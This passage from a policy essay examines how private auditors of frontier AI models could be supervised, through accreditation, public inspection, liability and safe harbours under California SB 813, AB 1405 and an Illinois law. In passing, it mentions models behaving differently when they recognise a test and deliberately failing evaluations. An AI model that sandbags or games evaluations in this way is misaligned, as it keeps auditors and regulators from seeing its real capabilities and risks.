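An outside body can check an auditor by examining its staff and methods before it sells any audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls for minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent review of auditors' work. She warns that without such standards, two developers could meet the same promise with very different audits. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so she has an interest in rules that favour accredited firms. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that such rules would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. That commentary is linked to another audit firm, A-LIGN, and has just as strong an interest in the rules.

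Both are probably right about the market. If buyers can't tell a thorough audit from a superficial one, a firm that spends three days will charge less than one that spends three months. A developer that wants an easy audit would prefer the cheaper firm anyway.

The choice of accreditation standard would determine which firms can compete. Schellman knows how to check whether a company's records match its procedures, while METR knows more about whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Desai concedes that neither technical nor assurance expertise automatically qualifies someone to assess every aspect of an AI system. A standard copied from cybersecurity audits could exclude the evaluators who understand models best, and an accredited firm could complete its paperwork correctly but miss that a model was deliberately failing its tests.

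#### A public oversight body

Oversight bodies can also inspect completed audits, as the PCAOB does in accounting. An inspector could reopen the file of an AI audit, repeat some of the checks, and find out why the auditor accepted a doubtful explanation.

An earlier 2026 version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write standards for AI auditors, according to the California State Assembly. Some standards would have covered legal compliance, and others safety well beyond the legal minimum. The final law instead leaves an existing agency to set criteria for recognising organisations, and does not require the agency to inspect finished audits.

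Under AB 1405, the agency may investigate an auditor after someone reports a violation. Relying on complaints worked badly for New York City's hiring law, and complaints about lenient AI audits may be rare because the audited company is unlikely to object and the public may never see the report. Complaints would then have to come from the auditor's own staff, whom the law protects from retaliation if they report misconduct.

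Supervision also costs money, and the state can recover its reasonable costs through registration fees. In 2025 the state agency estimated that an earlier version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). If 100 auditors shared a $5 million bill equally, each would owe $50,000 a year, a much heavier burden for a small nonprofit than for a large accounting firm.

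#### Liability and safe harbours

Courts could also hold auditors liable for bad audits. The Illinois Act requires the lead auditor to sign the report and certify its results, but the Act's penalties apply only to developers, so someone who relied on a careless audit would have to sue the auditor under other laws.

Making auditors liable for their mistakes would give them a reason to be thorough. It could also drive out small auditors, since a single judgment over a major cyberattack could bankrupt METR. The large accounting firms could afford liability insurance, but they have less experience with frontier models. Capping damages, except where an auditor lied or was reckless, might be a reasonable compromise.

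A safe harbour instead protects a developer from some lawsuits if it passes an audit. The nonprofit Fathom proposed SB 813, and LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes a version that might have shielded developers if an approved private body had certified their models. Supporters can argue that without this protection, a company takes a risk by commissioning an honest audit, because people harmed by its model could use the findings against it in court.

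If a clean audit gave developers full immunity from damages, they would have less reason to take precautions and more reason to seek lenient auditors. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance of having to pay $500 million in damages, an average cost of $10 million. A $3 million precaution that halved the chance would save it $5 million on average, so the developer has a good reason to take it. With full immunity, the precaution would save it nothing, and the developer would be willing to pay up to $10 million for an auditor who was sure to pass it.

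The final version of SB 813 treats an audit as evidence that is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. If that made courts 20% less likely to award damages, the precaution in the example would still save $4 million, more than it costs. The developer would have reason to get audited and to stay careful afterwards. California's compromise is better than immunity, although nobody knows yet how much weight judges will give these audits.

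### The case for and against supervised private auditors

California's approach relies on private auditors under a public supervisor. Supporters argue that private firms can recruit specialists faster than governments. The supervisor could then check a sample of the firms' audits with a much smaller staff than it would need to audit every company itself. National Law Review adds that a duty to have effective controls and let someone test them may stay useful longer than detailed rules on how to build a model.

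At a hearing on AB 1405, according to Citizen Portal, the head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, compared AI audits to financial audits. The California Chamber of Commerce called the bill's register of AI auditors premature because there are no objective standards for judging them, and warned that inconsistent audits would cause distrust. The Chamber represents businesses that might have to pay for audits, but it is right that the standards are missing. Waiting for standards also has a drawback, because auditors will probably have to do audits to learn which checks work.

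Companies could capture the supervisor as well as the auditors. SB 813 requires the working groups that help the state draft standards to include engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers will know things that officials don't and may spot ineffective rules, but their employers would benefit from an easy test. The groups must also include AI safety experts, though many of them have worked for a developer or hope to keep their access to one.

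The shortage of experts makes this worse, because the supervisor would have to hire from the same small group of people as the auditors and the developers. An official who could earn several times as much at Anthropic might not want a reputation there for being difficult. The UK government has attracted capable evaluators to its AI Security Institute, but the institute's budget is roughly ten times the California cost estimate for the register.

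Public supervision would not close the expectations gap either. Both California laws require the state to publish a notice that it isn't endorsing anyone, but few customers are likely to read it. In Illinois, a developer could truthfully advertise that it had passed an independent safety audit when the auditor had checked only whether the developer followed its own framework. Politicians could also mistake such an audit for proof of safety and decide that frontier AI needs no further regulation.

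These objections are stronger against the accord than against the state laws, because the accord has no public supervisor and no rule that would let readers see how narrow an audit was. Illinois could address several of them fairly cheaply by letting the attorney general read the unredacted reports and hire experts to repeat some of the checks. It could also adopt California's rule that auditors list what they could not examine, and require companies to put that list at the top of the public summary.
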